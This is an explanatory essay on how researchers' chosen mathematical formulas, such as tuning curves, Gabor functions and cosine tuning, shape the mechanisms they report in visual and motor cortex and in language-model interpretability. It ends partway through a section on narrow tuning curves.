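# How an Analyst's Mathematical Tools Shape the Mechanisms Found in Brains and Neural Networks

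## What it means to describe a unit with a chosen formula

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many small units that pass signals to one another. These units are nerve cells in a brain, and in an artificial network they are small calculations that each take in numbers and put out one number. Researchers want to know the mechanism of these systems, meaning which parts do what and how they work together to produce the system's behaviour. They usually start by describing units with mathematics already developed for other purposes. Vision researchers use the Gabor function, a striped patch that fades towards its edges, and movement researchers use the cosine. Researchers who study language models describe the activity of thousands of units as a sum of a few directions.

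Describing units with chosen formulas has led to real discoveries, but it has also hidden things, because a formula can take only certain shapes and fitting it to data always produces one of them. Any reported mechanism could therefore be a product of the researchers' mathematics rather than a feature of the system. Telling the two apart takes a handful of tools, most of which come from the neuroscience of vision.

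### From recordings to a curve

Neurons in area MT, a part of the monkey's visual cortex, respond to motion. To study one, an experimenter shows the monkey dots drifting in one direction, counts the electrical pulses (spikes) that the neuron fires, and repeats this for other directions. In *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation*, Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings of this kind, with twelve directions spaced 30 degrees apart. Experiments typically use eight or twelve directions because an animal performing a task completes a limited number of trials.

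The neuron fires a different number of spikes each time, even when the dots are the same. In these recordings, the standard deviation across repeats was a median 38% of the mean in one experiment and 72% in another. Experimenters therefore average over the repeats. A tuning curve plots the average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) describes it as the standard tool for characterising sensory neurons. A related description, the receptive field, is the pattern of weights with which a visual neuron sums light over space.

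Twelve averages still leave gaps. To fill them, the analyst fits a parametric form, meaning a formula with a few adjustable numbers. Wu and Van Hooser (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of orientation and direction tuning captures parameter uncertainty*, use a common one, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

R(θ) = C + A · exp(−d(θ, φ)² / 2σ²) + B · exp(−d(θ, φ + 180°)² / 2σ²)

Here R is the predicted response to direction θ, and d is the smaller angle between two directions. C is the part of the response that doesn't depend on direction. A is the height of a hump at the preferred direction φ, B is the height of a second hump at the opposite direction, and σ sets the width of both. In the usual method, least squares, a computer adjusts C, A, B, φ and σ to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula and the data.

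The formula fixes much of the curve's shape before anyone fits it to data. Whatever values the five numbers take, the curve can't have a third hump, each hump is symmetric, and the two humps have the same width and sit exactly 180 degrees apart.

### Scoring the fit

The residual is the difference between the data and the fitted formula's prediction. If a cell averages 22 spikes per second for upward motion and the formula predicts 19, the residual is 3 spikes per second. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the data that the formula accounts for. If the variance of the responses is 50 and the variance of the residuals is 10, the explained variance is 80%.

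Some of the residual is noise that no model could predict. The best score any model could reach, given that noise, is the noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give the standard expression for a model that researchers score by its correlation with the average of n repeats:

ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

S is the variance that the stimulus causes and N is the noise variance in a single trial. When the noise variance is four times the signal variance, the ceiling is about 0.45 for one trial and 0.85 for an average of ten.

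In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the stimulus accounted for only about 31% of the variance in the spike counts of 202 neurons from V1, the primary visual cortex, so a model that explains 30% of the total variance in such data is close to perfect. Researchers therefore often report the share of the explainable variance instead. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) reached a share of 0.73 for mouse V1 with a deep network, against 0.31 for a model with a single pattern of weights followed by a simple output curve. But the explainable variance must itself be estimated, and Maier and colleagues found that the existing methods underestimate it, each in different settings. Dividing a model's score by too low an estimate makes the model look more complete than it is.

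A flexible model can also fit the noise in its own data. Testing predictions on held-out data guards against this. Du and colleagues set aside 500 images, showed each one ten times, and scored their models on those images alone. The difficulty of the test depends on what the analyst holds out. In 2005, Carandini, Demb and colleagues described a model of a retinal cell in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* The model was fitted using randomly flickering light, and it explained 81% of the variance in the response to a new stretch of the same flicker. They warned that its performance would drop quickly with almost any change to the stimulus, even a change of contrast.

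Model comparison scores two or more rival formulas on the same data, adjusting for how flexible each one is. For example, *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* compares a curve with two unequal humps, a curve with two equal humps, and a flat line. The flat line is worth including because it adds "this neuron has no tuning" to the candidate set, the answers that the analysis could return.

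A larger comparison by Helmer and colleagues shows how little a good fit proves. They fitted eight formulas to every neuron, and by a standard test of fit, nearly every formula suited nearly every cell. They then made artificial data from a known curve, with realistic noise, and most of the formulas fitted those data well too. To choose between the formulas, they used the Akaike information criterion, a score that includes a penalty for each adjustable parameter. A bell curve wrapped round the circle scored best for only 6–15% of the real cells, while Fourier series, which are sums of cosines and sines, together scored best for 72–100%.

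Tests on artificial data weaken this result. When the true curve was a bell, the same criterion still ranked the most flexible Fourier series first. Testing a criterion on data with a known answer is called model recovery. The criterion did better among forms with equal numbers of adjustable parameters, and Helmer and colleagues argue on that basis that real tuning curves do depart from bells. With a stiffer penalty for extra parameters, however, forms with only four or five ranked highest.

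### Any signal fits a complete basis

A basis is a set of functions whose weighted sums can produce any signal of a given kind. For twelve responses spaced evenly around a circle, one basis consists of twelve functions: a constant, the cosines and sines that complete one to five cycles, and a cosine that completes six. Any twelve numbers can be written as a weighted sum of these functions, whether they are firing rates or the last digits of telephone numbers. Every neuron's tuning can therefore be written as a Fourier series, so we learn nothing about a particular neuron from the fact that its tuning can be written this way.

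Data can contradict the claim that three terms are enough, because a constant plus a cosine and sine of one cycle can produce only a small part of the possible shapes. A good fit should still be compared with the fit expected by chance. If the twelve numbers are independent random noise, each of the eleven functions other than the constant explains, on average, one eleventh of the variance. The one-cycle pair then explains 2/11 of it, or 18%, and a series that runs up to four cycles explains 8/11, or 73%, when the analyst scores the fit on the same data used to make it.

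Whether a few terms can describe a neuron also depends on the basis. A neuron that responds to only one of the twelve directions needs one term in a basis with one term per direction, but every frequency in the Fourier basis. A neuron with cosine tuning needs only one frequency in the Fourier basis, but most of the twelve terms in the direction basis. A short description is evidence about the neuron only if the analyst has also tried other bases and found that they give longer descriptions.

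Even careful work can blur the distinction between a property of the data and a choice made by the analyst. Maier and colleagues write brain recordings as weighted sums of K basis signals, note that any basis of the right kind will serve, and then suggest interpreting the basis signals as latent signals of neural activity. The recordings determine K but not the individual signals, because rotating the whole set gives a different set that fits exactly as well.

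### Activations, features and circuits

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of units. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Researchers can read every activation directly, and the same input ordinarily gives the same activations, so they largely avoid the noise that neuroscientists face. They still have to choose how to describe each unit.

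Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts, but single units are hard to use in such explanations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) recounts an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of units in the smaller GPT-2. The descriptions matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 units well but failed for the vast majority. Many units respond to several unrelated concepts.

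Researchers therefore often work with features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many units. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a given computation. Keller and Eisenmann give an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model went through an internal step for Texas before answering Austin. A researcher can test such an account with an intervention, such as altering the values at the Texas step and checking whether the answer changes.

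The point about bases applies here too. A layer of 1,000 units yields 1,000 numbers, and any 1,000 independent directions form a basis for them. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, give one possible description of the activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that it is not the only one.

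### Four ways a formula gets into a finding

The formula can shape an experiment before it starts, through the choice of inputs. In his 2004 slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, the neuroscientist Olshausen calculated that a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 grey levels allows more than 10¹⁰⁰ images, far too many to test. Experimenters therefore chose spots, gratings and white noise, which are ideal for characterising a system that simply adds up its inputs. Neurons do not simply add up their inputs, so their responses to gratings may not predict their responses to a forest. *Mega-scale movie-fields in the mouse visuo-hippocampal network* suggests how much tuning simple stimuli can miss. It found that 96.6% of 6,785 visual neurons were tuned to a silent film, nearly double the share reported for stimuli such as Gabor patches in the same dataset. The comparison is loose, since the patches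 were shown for 250 milliseconds and the film frames for 30, and the analyses also differed.

Some units are excluded before the analysis begins. *Model-based analysis of pattern motion processing in mouse primary visual cortex* starts from 4,088 imaged neurons and keeps 877, after tests for responsiveness and for selectivity among eight gratings and plaids. Du and colleagues kept 14,504 of 29,608, but they tested whether a neuron responded reliably to repeated natural images. That test is easier to defend because an unreliable neuron's responses are little help in comparing models. Dropping cells for weak selectivity is riskier, since a cell may be selective for a stimulus that wasn't shown. Definitions can have the same effect as exclusion. Carandini and colleagues observe that V1's "simple cells" are by definition the ones whose responses follow from their receptive fields, so a cell that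 doesn't fit is called a "complex cell" and doesn't count against the rule. With language models, prompts are left out instead, since circuit tracing works for only some types, as Keller and Eisenmann note.

Fitting a formula also gives the closest curve of the chosen type, even when the neuron's real response has a different shape. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* fits a bell curve and an S-shaped curve to each neuron's averages and shows whichever fits better, so a neuron with two peaks would still appear as one or the other. For one cell in the data of Helmer and colleagues, all eight formulas looked reasonable, but their estimates of where one of its peaks lay differed by up to 64 degrees. Error bars on the fitted numbers do not include this uncertainty about which formula to use. The method of Wu and Van Hooser gives a full range of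 plausible values for the preferred direction, which is a clear improvement over a single best value for a weakly tuned cell, but it assumes that the two-hump formula is correct.

Later theory may then start from the formula rather than the data. *Biologically-Based Computation* describes a modelling technique whose first step is to assign a desired tuning curve to each artificial neuron. This is a legitimate way to build a model, but the model's success is not new evidence for the curve. Butts and Goldman calculated which stimuli a neuron with a bell-shaped curve encodes best. With little noise, these were 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus was at the peak itself. The low-noise result depends on the curve's slope, which comes from the formula. A bell curve is steepest one σ from its peak, while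 a cosine is steepest 90 degrees from its peak. Two formulas that fit the same twelve averages about equally well can thus lead to different conclusions about the neuron's function.

### The case for a simple formula

Researchers still have to make choices when they don't fit a formula. Helmer and colleagues proposed a "model-free" method that takes the peak directly from the averages, but it relies on twelve chosen directions, on averaging, and on a rule for what counts as a peak. Its results mostly agreed with those from fitted curves, which suggests that the choice of formula is often harmless.

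Another advantage of a simple formula is that it can be clearly wrong. For decades, the standard model of early vision was the linear receptive field, a weighted sum of light. Carandini and colleagues credit it with helping researchers recognize which results were surprising, and attempts to test it led to the discovery of nonlinear effects in the retina, thalamus and cortex. None of these effects would have stood out against a model flexible enough to fit everything. Du and colleagues, whose own networks predict far better than the classical models, still hold that simple models can be more useful for understanding what neurons encode.

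Researchers cannot be expected to measure without assumptions. Hu and colleagues make a more workable demand in Principle 0, the basis of their scheme for inferring mechanisms. It holds that every such inference depends on the measurement, and that researchers should ask how much of their interpretation comes from the way they measured. They argue from earlier studies rather than a new experiment. In activation patching, for instance, a researcher copies activations from one run of a network into another to see which parts matter, and the answer can change with how the researcher corrupts the input and which score they use to judge the result.

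The obvious way to apply the principle is to repeat the analysis with a different measurement. Helmer and colleagues did this when studying the effects of attention. They compared experimental conditions using each of the eight formulas, and then using a mixture that took the best formula for each cell. Most comparisons gave the same result under all nine, but in many others, whether attention had a significant effect depended on the formula.

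## Gabor functions and the visual cortex since 1980

For more than forty years, vision researchers have used one formula, the Gabor function, to describe neurons in V1. They apply it mainly to simple cells, whose responses are approximately a weighted sum of the light in a small part of the image. The formula helped them find a mistake in a leading theory of vision. In some comparisons, they have also excluded cells that the formula doesn't fit.

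### The formula and its eight numbers

A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped hump. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, uses this version:

h(x′, y′) = A · exp(−x′²/2σx² − y′²/2σy²) · cos(2πf x′ + φ)

x′ = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

y′ = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The value h is the weight the cell gives to light at one point of the image. Extra light makes the cell fire more where h is positive and less where h is negative. The last two lines move the origin to the centre of the receptive field, (x₀, y₀), and rotate the axes by the angle θ, which sets the orientation.

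The cosine produces parallel stripes of alternating sign. Their frequency f is the number of cycles per degree of visual angle, and a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. The exponential is the hump, or envelope, that makes the stripes fade. Its width is σx across the stripes and σy along them, and A sets the overall strength. The phase φ slides the stripes under the envelope. With a phase of zero, one stripe sits in the middle with a matching flank on each side, so the field is even-symmetric. With a phase of 90 degrees, the middle falls between a positive stripe and a negative one, and the field is odd-symmetric.

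Whatever values these eight numbers take, the stripes are evenly spaced and straight, with no curves or corners, and the envelope is symmetric about its centre.

### Why researchers expected this shape

Gabor used a one-dimensional version of the function in a theory of communication in 1946. Marcelja proposed in 1980 that simple cells have receptive fields shaped like this function, and Daugman extended the proposal to two dimensions in 1985. Both were interested in the trade-off between locating a stripe precisely, which requires a small filter, and measuring the spacing between stripes, which requires a filter large enough to cover more of the pattern.

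The trade-off has an exact limit. If a filter's spread in space is the standard deviation of its squared magnitude, and its spread in frequency is defined the same way from its Fourier transform, the product of the two spreads can't fall below 1/4π. For an envelope exp(−x²/2σ²) multiplied by a complex wave, the spread in space is σ/√2 and the spread in frequency is 1/(2√2πσ), so their product is exactly 1/4π for any σ. If simple cells were Gabor functions, they would therefore seem to record position and spacing together as precisely as is mathematically possible.

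That argument depends on the word "complex". A complex wave has two parts, a cosine and a sine, while a neuron has only one weight at each point. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* summarises Stork and Wilson's 1990 objections. They argued that only complex Gabor functions reach the limit, and that among real functions the derivatives of a Gaussian reach it instead. They also pointed out that other functions had fitted data from neurons and human observers better than Gabor functions in many comparisons.

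Gaussian derivatives look much like Gabor functions. The first derivative of a bell curve has one positive and one negative lobe, and the second has a central lobe with a flank on each side. An analyst chooses a Gaussian derivative by setting a width and the number of times to differentiate, as *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* explains. A Gabor function needs a width and a frequency instead. Parker, Hawken and Blakemore (1987) proposed another form for the monkey's visual cortex, a sum of differences between Gaussians. So analysts already had several striped shapes to choose from when the Gabor function was becoming standard.

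### The test on cat cells

Testing a two-dimensional formula requires two-dimensional measurements. Webster and De Valois (1985) pointed out that earlier experimenters had varied orientation only at a cell's preferred spatial frequency, and spatial frequency only at its preferred orientation, so they could have missed strong responses to other combinations.

Jones and Palmer (1987) measured the spatial weights of simple cells in cats and the cells' responses across the two-dimensional range of orientations and frequencies. They fitted a Gabor function to each cell by least squares. They found that, for every cell, the residual in space had no visible structure and was statistically indistinguishable from random error. The residuals in frequency were also small and unstructured, although the data didn't allow a rigorous test there. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways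 Based on Efficient Coding*, a later modelling paper, took the fitted values for 25 cells from Jones and Palmer's table.

An unstructured residual is good evidence that a formula fits the data to within the recording noise. But many formulas passed a similar test in Helmer and colleagues' study, so such a residual doesn't rule out another formula of nearly the same shape. Comparing a cell's measured spatial weights with its measured frequency response gives better evidence for the Gabor description. If the cell adds up light, its frequency response must be the Fourier transform of its spatial weights, and a Gabor function fitted to either should have the same parameters. Most of the parameters did agree closely, and noise or a flexible formula wouldn't produce that agreement between independent measurements.

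Jones and Palmer went further and concluded that an optimal strategy for sampling images seemed to have evolved. Their data support this conclusion much less strongly. A receptive field can have a certain shape for many reasons, and according to Stork and Wilson's argument, a real-valued Gabor function isn't optimal in the intended sense.

### Deriving the shape from natural images

A more convincing explanation would start from what vision has to do and arrive at the shape without assuming it. Olshausen and Field published one in 1996, called sparse coding. As Ringach describes it, the theory treats a patch of an image as a weighted sum of building blocks plus an error:

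I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ bᵢ(x, y) + ε(x, y)

Each bᵢ is a small picture and each aᵢ is the amount of it in the patch. The algorithm looks for amounts that keep both the error and a penalty on activity low:

½ Σ ε(x, y)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

S grows with the size of aᵢ, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. The penalty favours descriptions in which most of the amounts are near zero. The algorithm also adjusts the building blocks over many patches of natural scenes, and they end up as small, oriented, striped patterns much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

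The result was persuasive because nobody had put a Gabor function into the algorithm. But the theory still assumes that the cortex represents an image as a linear sum, that squared error is the right measure of accuracy, and that activity should be sparse. A related method, independent component analysis, drops the error term and looks for amounts that are statistically independent of one another. It also produces striped patches.

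Both theories matched the cortex when judged by eye. Checking them properly required a way to compare whole populations of cells, and the Gabor formula was most useful here.

### Blobs that the theories had missed

Ringach recorded from simple cells in anaesthetised macaques while showing a rapid sequence of gratings with different orientations, frequencies and phases. He correlated each cell's spikes with the gratings that preceded them to work out how much each grating contributed to the cell's receptive field, then added the gratings in those proportions to map the field. He fitted a Gabor function to each map at the delay between grating and spike where the map was strongest.

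To compare shapes, he reduced each fit to two numbers, nx = σx f and ny = σy f, which give the width and length of the envelope in cycles of the wave. Moving, rotating, enlarging or shifting the phase of a field changes neither number, so two cells with the same pair have the same basic shape even if their fields differ in size.

The value of nx determines how distinct a field's stripes are. In an even-symmetric field, the flanks are strongest about half a cycle from the centre, where the envelope has fallen to exp(−1/(8nx²)) of its peak. If nx is 0.5, the envelope there is at 61% of its peak and the field has clear flanks. If nx is 0.2, the envelope is at 4% and the field is a blob with almost no stripes.

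Macaque cells lay roughly along a single curve in this plot, from blobs near the origin to fields with several long stripes further out. The fields from both theories had too many stripes, and almost none were blobs, which are common in monkey V1. In sparse coding, a unit's receptive field isn't the same as its building block, so to make the comparison fair, Ringach used receptive fields that Olshausen had obtained by running a simulated mapping experiment on the model.

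Two fitted numbers per cell, nx and ny, showed clearly that the model and the monkey differed. Someone comparing only pictures of their striped patches could easily have called them similar. The formula revealed the difference because it can describe both blobs and stripes, with different values of nx and ny.

Ringach also found that the phases of the macaque cells clustered near even and odd symmetry, whereas earlier studies in cats had found phases spread evenly. To check whether his method had produced the clusters, he simulated cells with random phases and ran them through the same measurement and fit, and no clusters appeared. This test, a form of model recovery, makes an artefact of the fitting unlikely, but it can't show whether the two species differ or the older measurements were too noisy.

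The Gabor function also affected which cells entered the comparison. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because of signs that the eyes had moved. At four cycles per degree, a movement of one thirtieth of a degree shifts the phase by 48 degrees, so a check was necessary. One sign was a significant change in the fitted Gabor's centre or phase between the two halves of a recording. He separately left out cells whose fitted phase drifted during the response, most of them selective for the direction of motion. A single, steady Gabor function therefore had a good chance of describing the 70 remaining cells.

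### How theorists repaired sparse coding

Ringach warned that the predictions of sparse coding depend on the choice of images, how the modeller preprocesses them and the details of the algorithm. He said nobody had explored these thoroughly, and he didn't conclude that sparse coding was wrong. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* later supported his warning by comparing two ways of filtering the images before learning. Low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail, gave a distribution of shapes closer to that of the recorded cells than whitening did, which evens out the strength of different frequencies.

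Changing the meaning of "sparse" also helped. Rehn and Sommer's algorithm keeps the number of active units low, rather than total activity, and it learned blobs and long edges as well as the familiar striped patches. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) got the same variety from a network closer to biology, in which units send spikes and each connection changes using only information available at that connection. They trained 1,536 units on 256-pixel image patches, and the shapes of the units' fields covered the range of the macaque data in a plot of Gabor width against length.

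That plot includes only 116 of the 250 macaque receptive fields that Zylberberg and colleagues had from Ringach, because the Gabor fit did not converge to an acceptable answer for the others. They had good reasons to exclude some fields, such as those that ran off the edge of the mapped area, but a match between model and brain in Gabor coordinates still covers less than half of the recorded fields. The LGN-V1 model's plot of shapes similarly leaves out model fields with a fitting error above 40%. Curved or irregular fields could therefore be common in the cortex without ever counting against a theory in plots of this kind.

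### Which neurons and which stimuli

By 2004, Olshausen himself was arguing that the standard picture of V1 rested on a skewed sample of neurons. His slides, based on a chapter he wrote with Field, gave rough estimates of how many neurons researchers miss. Researchers miss 5–10% because electrodes detect large spikes more easily than small ones. They pass over another 5–10% that don't respond to the stimuli used, and 50–60% that fire too rarely to be noticed. Allowing for overlap between these groups, he considered 40% a generous estimate of the share of neurons that researchers had adequately sampled.

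The figure for quiet neurons depends on assumptions about firing rates, so the direction of the bias is clearer than its size. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution, as in one of his illustrations, and experimenters overlook any cell below one spike per second, they would miss 63% of cells when the average rate is one spike per second but only 22% when it is four.

Olshausen also argued that theories are biased because researchers who need to tell a story look for cases where a theory explains the data and spend less time on cases where it does badly. He asked whether even the division into simple and complex cells was real or a result of testing neurons with bars of light. A complex cell responds to a bright or dark stripe of the right orientation, almost regardless of the stripe's exact position.

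Other evidence in the slides concerns influences from outside the receptive field, which a Gabor function cannot represent. Knierim and Van Essen placed texture around the receptive fields of 122 cells and found that it reduced the cells' responses by 34% on average. Arieli and colleagues reported that ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for up to 80% of the variance in a V1 neuron's responses.

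### Same cells, different basis

Measuring a neuron's receptive field twice, with different sets of stimuli, is a direct way to find out whether the result reflects the neuron or the stimuli. Ringach noticed that receptive fields in cats seemed to have slightly fewer stripes than those in monkeys, but Jones and Palmer had measured the cat cells with small spots of light, while he had measured the monkey cells with gratings. He suggested that spots might make fields look smaller, because weak responses at the edge fail to reach the threshold for firing.

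Victor, Mechler and colleagues (2005), in *Responses of V1 Neurons to Two-Dimensional Hermite Functions*, designed an experiment around this question. A two-dimensional Hermite function is a polynomial multiplied by a Gaussian. Like Gabor functions, Hermite functions are compact in both space and frequency, though they are optimal by a different definition of compactness. They also fall naturally into complete bases, which Gabor functions do not. Victor and colleagues used a Cartesian basis, whose patterns look like faded gratings and checkerboards, and a polar basis, whose patterns look like faded rings and dartboards. The two sets have the same contrast, size and range of frequencies, and any pattern in one is a weighted sum of patterns in the other.

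They showed 36 patterns from each basis, each also in negative, with bright and dark exchanged. After removing duplicates and adding four blank screens, this made 142 stimuli, each lasting a quarter of a second and repeated eight to sixteen times. They analysed the spike counts with a model that has two filters:

R(S) = R₀ + ∫ S·L + | ∫ S·E |

R₀ is the firing rate without a stimulus. The filter L accounts for responses that change sign when the pattern S does, and E accounts for responses that are the same for a pattern and its negative. In an ideal simple cell, L equals E, so the negative of a good pattern produces no response, while an ideal complex cell has no L.

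Measuring the filters takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a cell fires 14 spikes to a pattern, 4 to its negative and 3 to a blank screen. The pattern's contribution to L is half the difference between the first two responses, or 5. Its contribution to E is the average of those two responses minus the response to the blank, or 6. Repeating this for all 36 patterns in one basis gives maps of both filters that are complete except for the signs of the contributions to E.

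The model has one free parameter for each response, so it fits the results from either basis exactly. Comparing the filters from the two bases tests the model, because they must match if the neuron filters its input and then rectifies the result.

Victor and colleagues isolated 63 units in three cats and two macaques, and 51 of them responded to the patterns. In 37 of those 51, the two bases gave significantly different results. The shape of the apparent receptive field differed in 28 units, the overall size of the response differed in 21, and some units differed in both. These differences were about as common in simple cells as in complex cells, and in cats as in macaques.

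Some individual cells bear on Olshausen's doubt about the two classes. One cat neuron was classified as complex when tested with gratings, and, as expected, it responded in nearly the same way to a Cartesian pattern and its negative. But many of its responses to polar patterns depended strongly on which parts were bright and which were dark, as a simple cell's would. Another neuron recorded at the same site behaved as the standard model predicts with both sets of patterns.

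The sample was small and the animals were anaesthetised, so the exact share of misfits may not carry over to other conditions. Still, a general adjustment to contrast can't easily explain the differences, because the two sets match in contrast, size and frequency content. Victor and colleagues also showed that a single filter with a simple output curve can't explain them, and neither can many versions of the usual model of complex cells. For the 37 units, a Gabor function fitted to responses to gratings would summarise those responses accurately but would be misleading as a description of the neuron.

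### Estimating first and fitting afterwards

One remedy is to estimate a cell's filter from natural images without assuming its shape, and then test whether a Gabor function fits. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues did this with cats in *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (2024). They used 7,500 photographs to train their models and held back 1,875 others, each shown 20 times, for the final test.

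Their model is a small neural network for each cell. It slides one filter, whose weights can take any pattern, across the image and over time. The network leaves positive outputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by an adjustable number, α. It then adds up the results, giving most weight to the middle of the receptive field. When α is 1, the calculation reduces to a single weighted sum followed by an output curve, which is the standard model of a simple cell. When α is 0, the network adds up only the positive outputs from many shifted copies of the filter, so its response depends less on a stripe's exact position, as in a complex cell.

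Most of the spatial filters fit a Gabor function well. This is stronger support than a direct Gabor fit provides, since the network could have learned a different shape. Many fields had no orientation, including some with a round centre and a contrasting surround, so Ringach's blobs were not peculiar to macaques or to mapping with gratings. The values of α varied continuously between simple and complex cells, with no gap to suggest a natural boundary. The models trained on photographs also predicted the cells' tuning curves for gratings, which is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs.

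The network is still built on assumptions. All the shifted copies share one filter, and the weighting across the receptive field is always a Gaussian. If a neuron combined different patterns in two parts of its field, the network would fit a single compromise between them.

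## Cosine tuning, rotations and the motor cortex since 1982

The motor cortex helps to control voluntary movement. In the 1980s, researchers began to describe the firing rate of each of its neurons as a cosine function of the direction of arm movement. Since 2012, many have instead described the neurons together, as a system whose activity rotates. Both descriptions fit recordings well and led to useful work, but critics later showed for each that very different mechanisms would produce much the same fit.

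### Eight directions and a cosine

Earlier experimenters had usually compared two opposite movements, such as a push and a pull, and two points can't show the shape of a tuning curve. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, used eight directions. They trained four monkeys to move a handle from the centre of a circle to one of eight lights, 45 degrees apart and 8 centimetres away. For each neuron, they averaged the firing rate from the moment the light came on until the movement ended, and fitted this formula:

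rate = b + k · cos(θ − φ)

Here θ is the direction of movement, b is the average rate over all directions, φ is the preferred direction, and k is the depth of the tuning. One of their cells had b = 32.4, k = 22.6 and φ = 161°. It fired about 55 spikes per second for movements in its preferred direction and about 10 for movements in the opposite direction. The cosine explained 95% of the variance in its eight average rates.

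They found 606 neurons related to movements of the shoulder or elbow. Of these, 323 were active in the task, and 241 had a single preferred direction. The cosine explained at least 70% of the variance for 181 cells, or 75% of the tuned cells, 56% of the active ones and 30% of all 606. The responses of another 55 cells also varied with direction, but irregularly.

Chance can't explain this. If the eight averages were independent random noise, a cosine would explain 29% of their variance on average, and at least 70% only about one time in twenty. But the 60 tuned cells that the cosine fitted less well had narrow, bell-shaped curves, with responses to only a few directions.

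### From firing rates to a direction

A single cosine-tuned neuron can't identify a direction, because it fires at the same rate for two directions on either side of its peak. In 1986, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner described a way to combine many neurons, the population vector. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives it as a weighted sum:

P(θ) = Σ wᵢ(θ) · Cᵢ

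Cᵢ is an arrow of length one in the preferred direction of neuron i, and wᵢ is the weight of that neuron, for instance the amount by which its rate differs from its average. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, each with a tuning depth of 10 spikes per second. For a movement at 30 degrees, their rates change by +8.7, +5, −8.7 and −5. The weighted arrows add up to 17.3 to the right and 10 upwards, a direction of exactly 30 degrees.

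Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988) used 475 tuned cells to show, in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets in Three-Dimensional Space*, that the method also works for free reaches in three dimensions. The method later became a basis for brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. In 2008, Velliste, Schwartz and colleagues used population vectors to let monkeys feed themselves with a robot arm. In 2013, Collinger and colleagues used a related linear method with a paralysed woman, who learned to move a robot arm and hand in seven independent ways.

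These devices are the best practical argument for cosine tuning, but a decoder needs only a reliable relationship between firing rates and direction. It would work just as well if the neurons controlled muscles whose activity happened to depend on direction.

### Why neurons that control muscles would look the same

Georgopoulos and colleagues pointed out in 1982 that their task partly confounded the direction of movement with the direction of force. In 1988, Mussa-Ivaldi raised the more general objection that neurons in the motor cortex might not encode movement direction at all, and proposed that they encode changes in muscle length instead.

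The mathematics is short. Suppose that a muscle's length depends smoothly on where the hand is, and that the muscle lengthens by gx for each centimetre the hand moves right and by gy for each centimetre it moves up. If the hand moves a short distance d in direction θ, the change in length is approximately:

d · (gx cos θ + gy sin θ) = d · g · cos(θ − φ)

Here g is √(gx² + gy²), and φ is the direction in which the muscle lengthens fastest. If gx is 0.06 and gy is 0.08, an 8-centimetre movement changes the muscle's length by about 0.8 · cos(θ − 53°) centimetres. A neuron whose rate follows this change is cosine-tuned with a preferred direction of 53 degrees, even though it encodes the length of one muscle. Any smooth function of hand position gives a similar result for small movements. Force does too, because the component of a force along a muscle's line of pull is proportional to the cosine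 of the angle between them.

Sanger extended the argument to the population vector in 1994. If firing rates depend linearly on some quantity that itself depends linearly on the movement's direction, a weighted sum of the rates can recover the direction, provided that the neurons don't all share one axis. He concluded that a population vector exists under very general conditions, so finding one is only weak evidence that the cortex uses any particular set of coordinates.

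In 2000, Todorov built a model in which the cortex activates muscles directly. A muscle produces less force when it shortens quickly, so the cortex must activate it more strongly to get the same force during a fast movement. Neurons that only drive muscles would therefore seem tuned to the velocity of the hand. *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again*, a later modelling paper, similarly attributes directional tuning to the geometry of movement and the dynamics of muscles.

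The motor cortex may still encode direction, but testing this requires an experiment in which encoding direction and encoding muscles would produce different results. One option is to have the animal push against an object that doesn't move. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* reports that directional tuning appears in this task too, and that the preferred directions of cells recorded in both movement and pushing tasks agreed to varying degrees. A neuron that encoded only the direction of actual motion should have had no tuning when nothing moved.

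Another option is to change the arm's posture so that the same movement in space needs different muscles. Kakei, Hoffman and Strick did this in 1999 by turning a monkey's forearm and recording neurons during wrist movements. Some neurons' preferred directions turned with the muscles, and others stayed fixed in space. Cosine tuning describes both groups, so a better fit to the original eight directions could not have separated them.

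### A narrow curve that a cosine fits well

The cosine also has a fixed width. The fitted numbers change its height, depth and peak, but it always takes 180 degrees to rise above its midpoint and fall back again. Real tuning curves can be much narrower than this without making the fit look bad. An example is:

f(θ) = exp(2(cos θ − 1))

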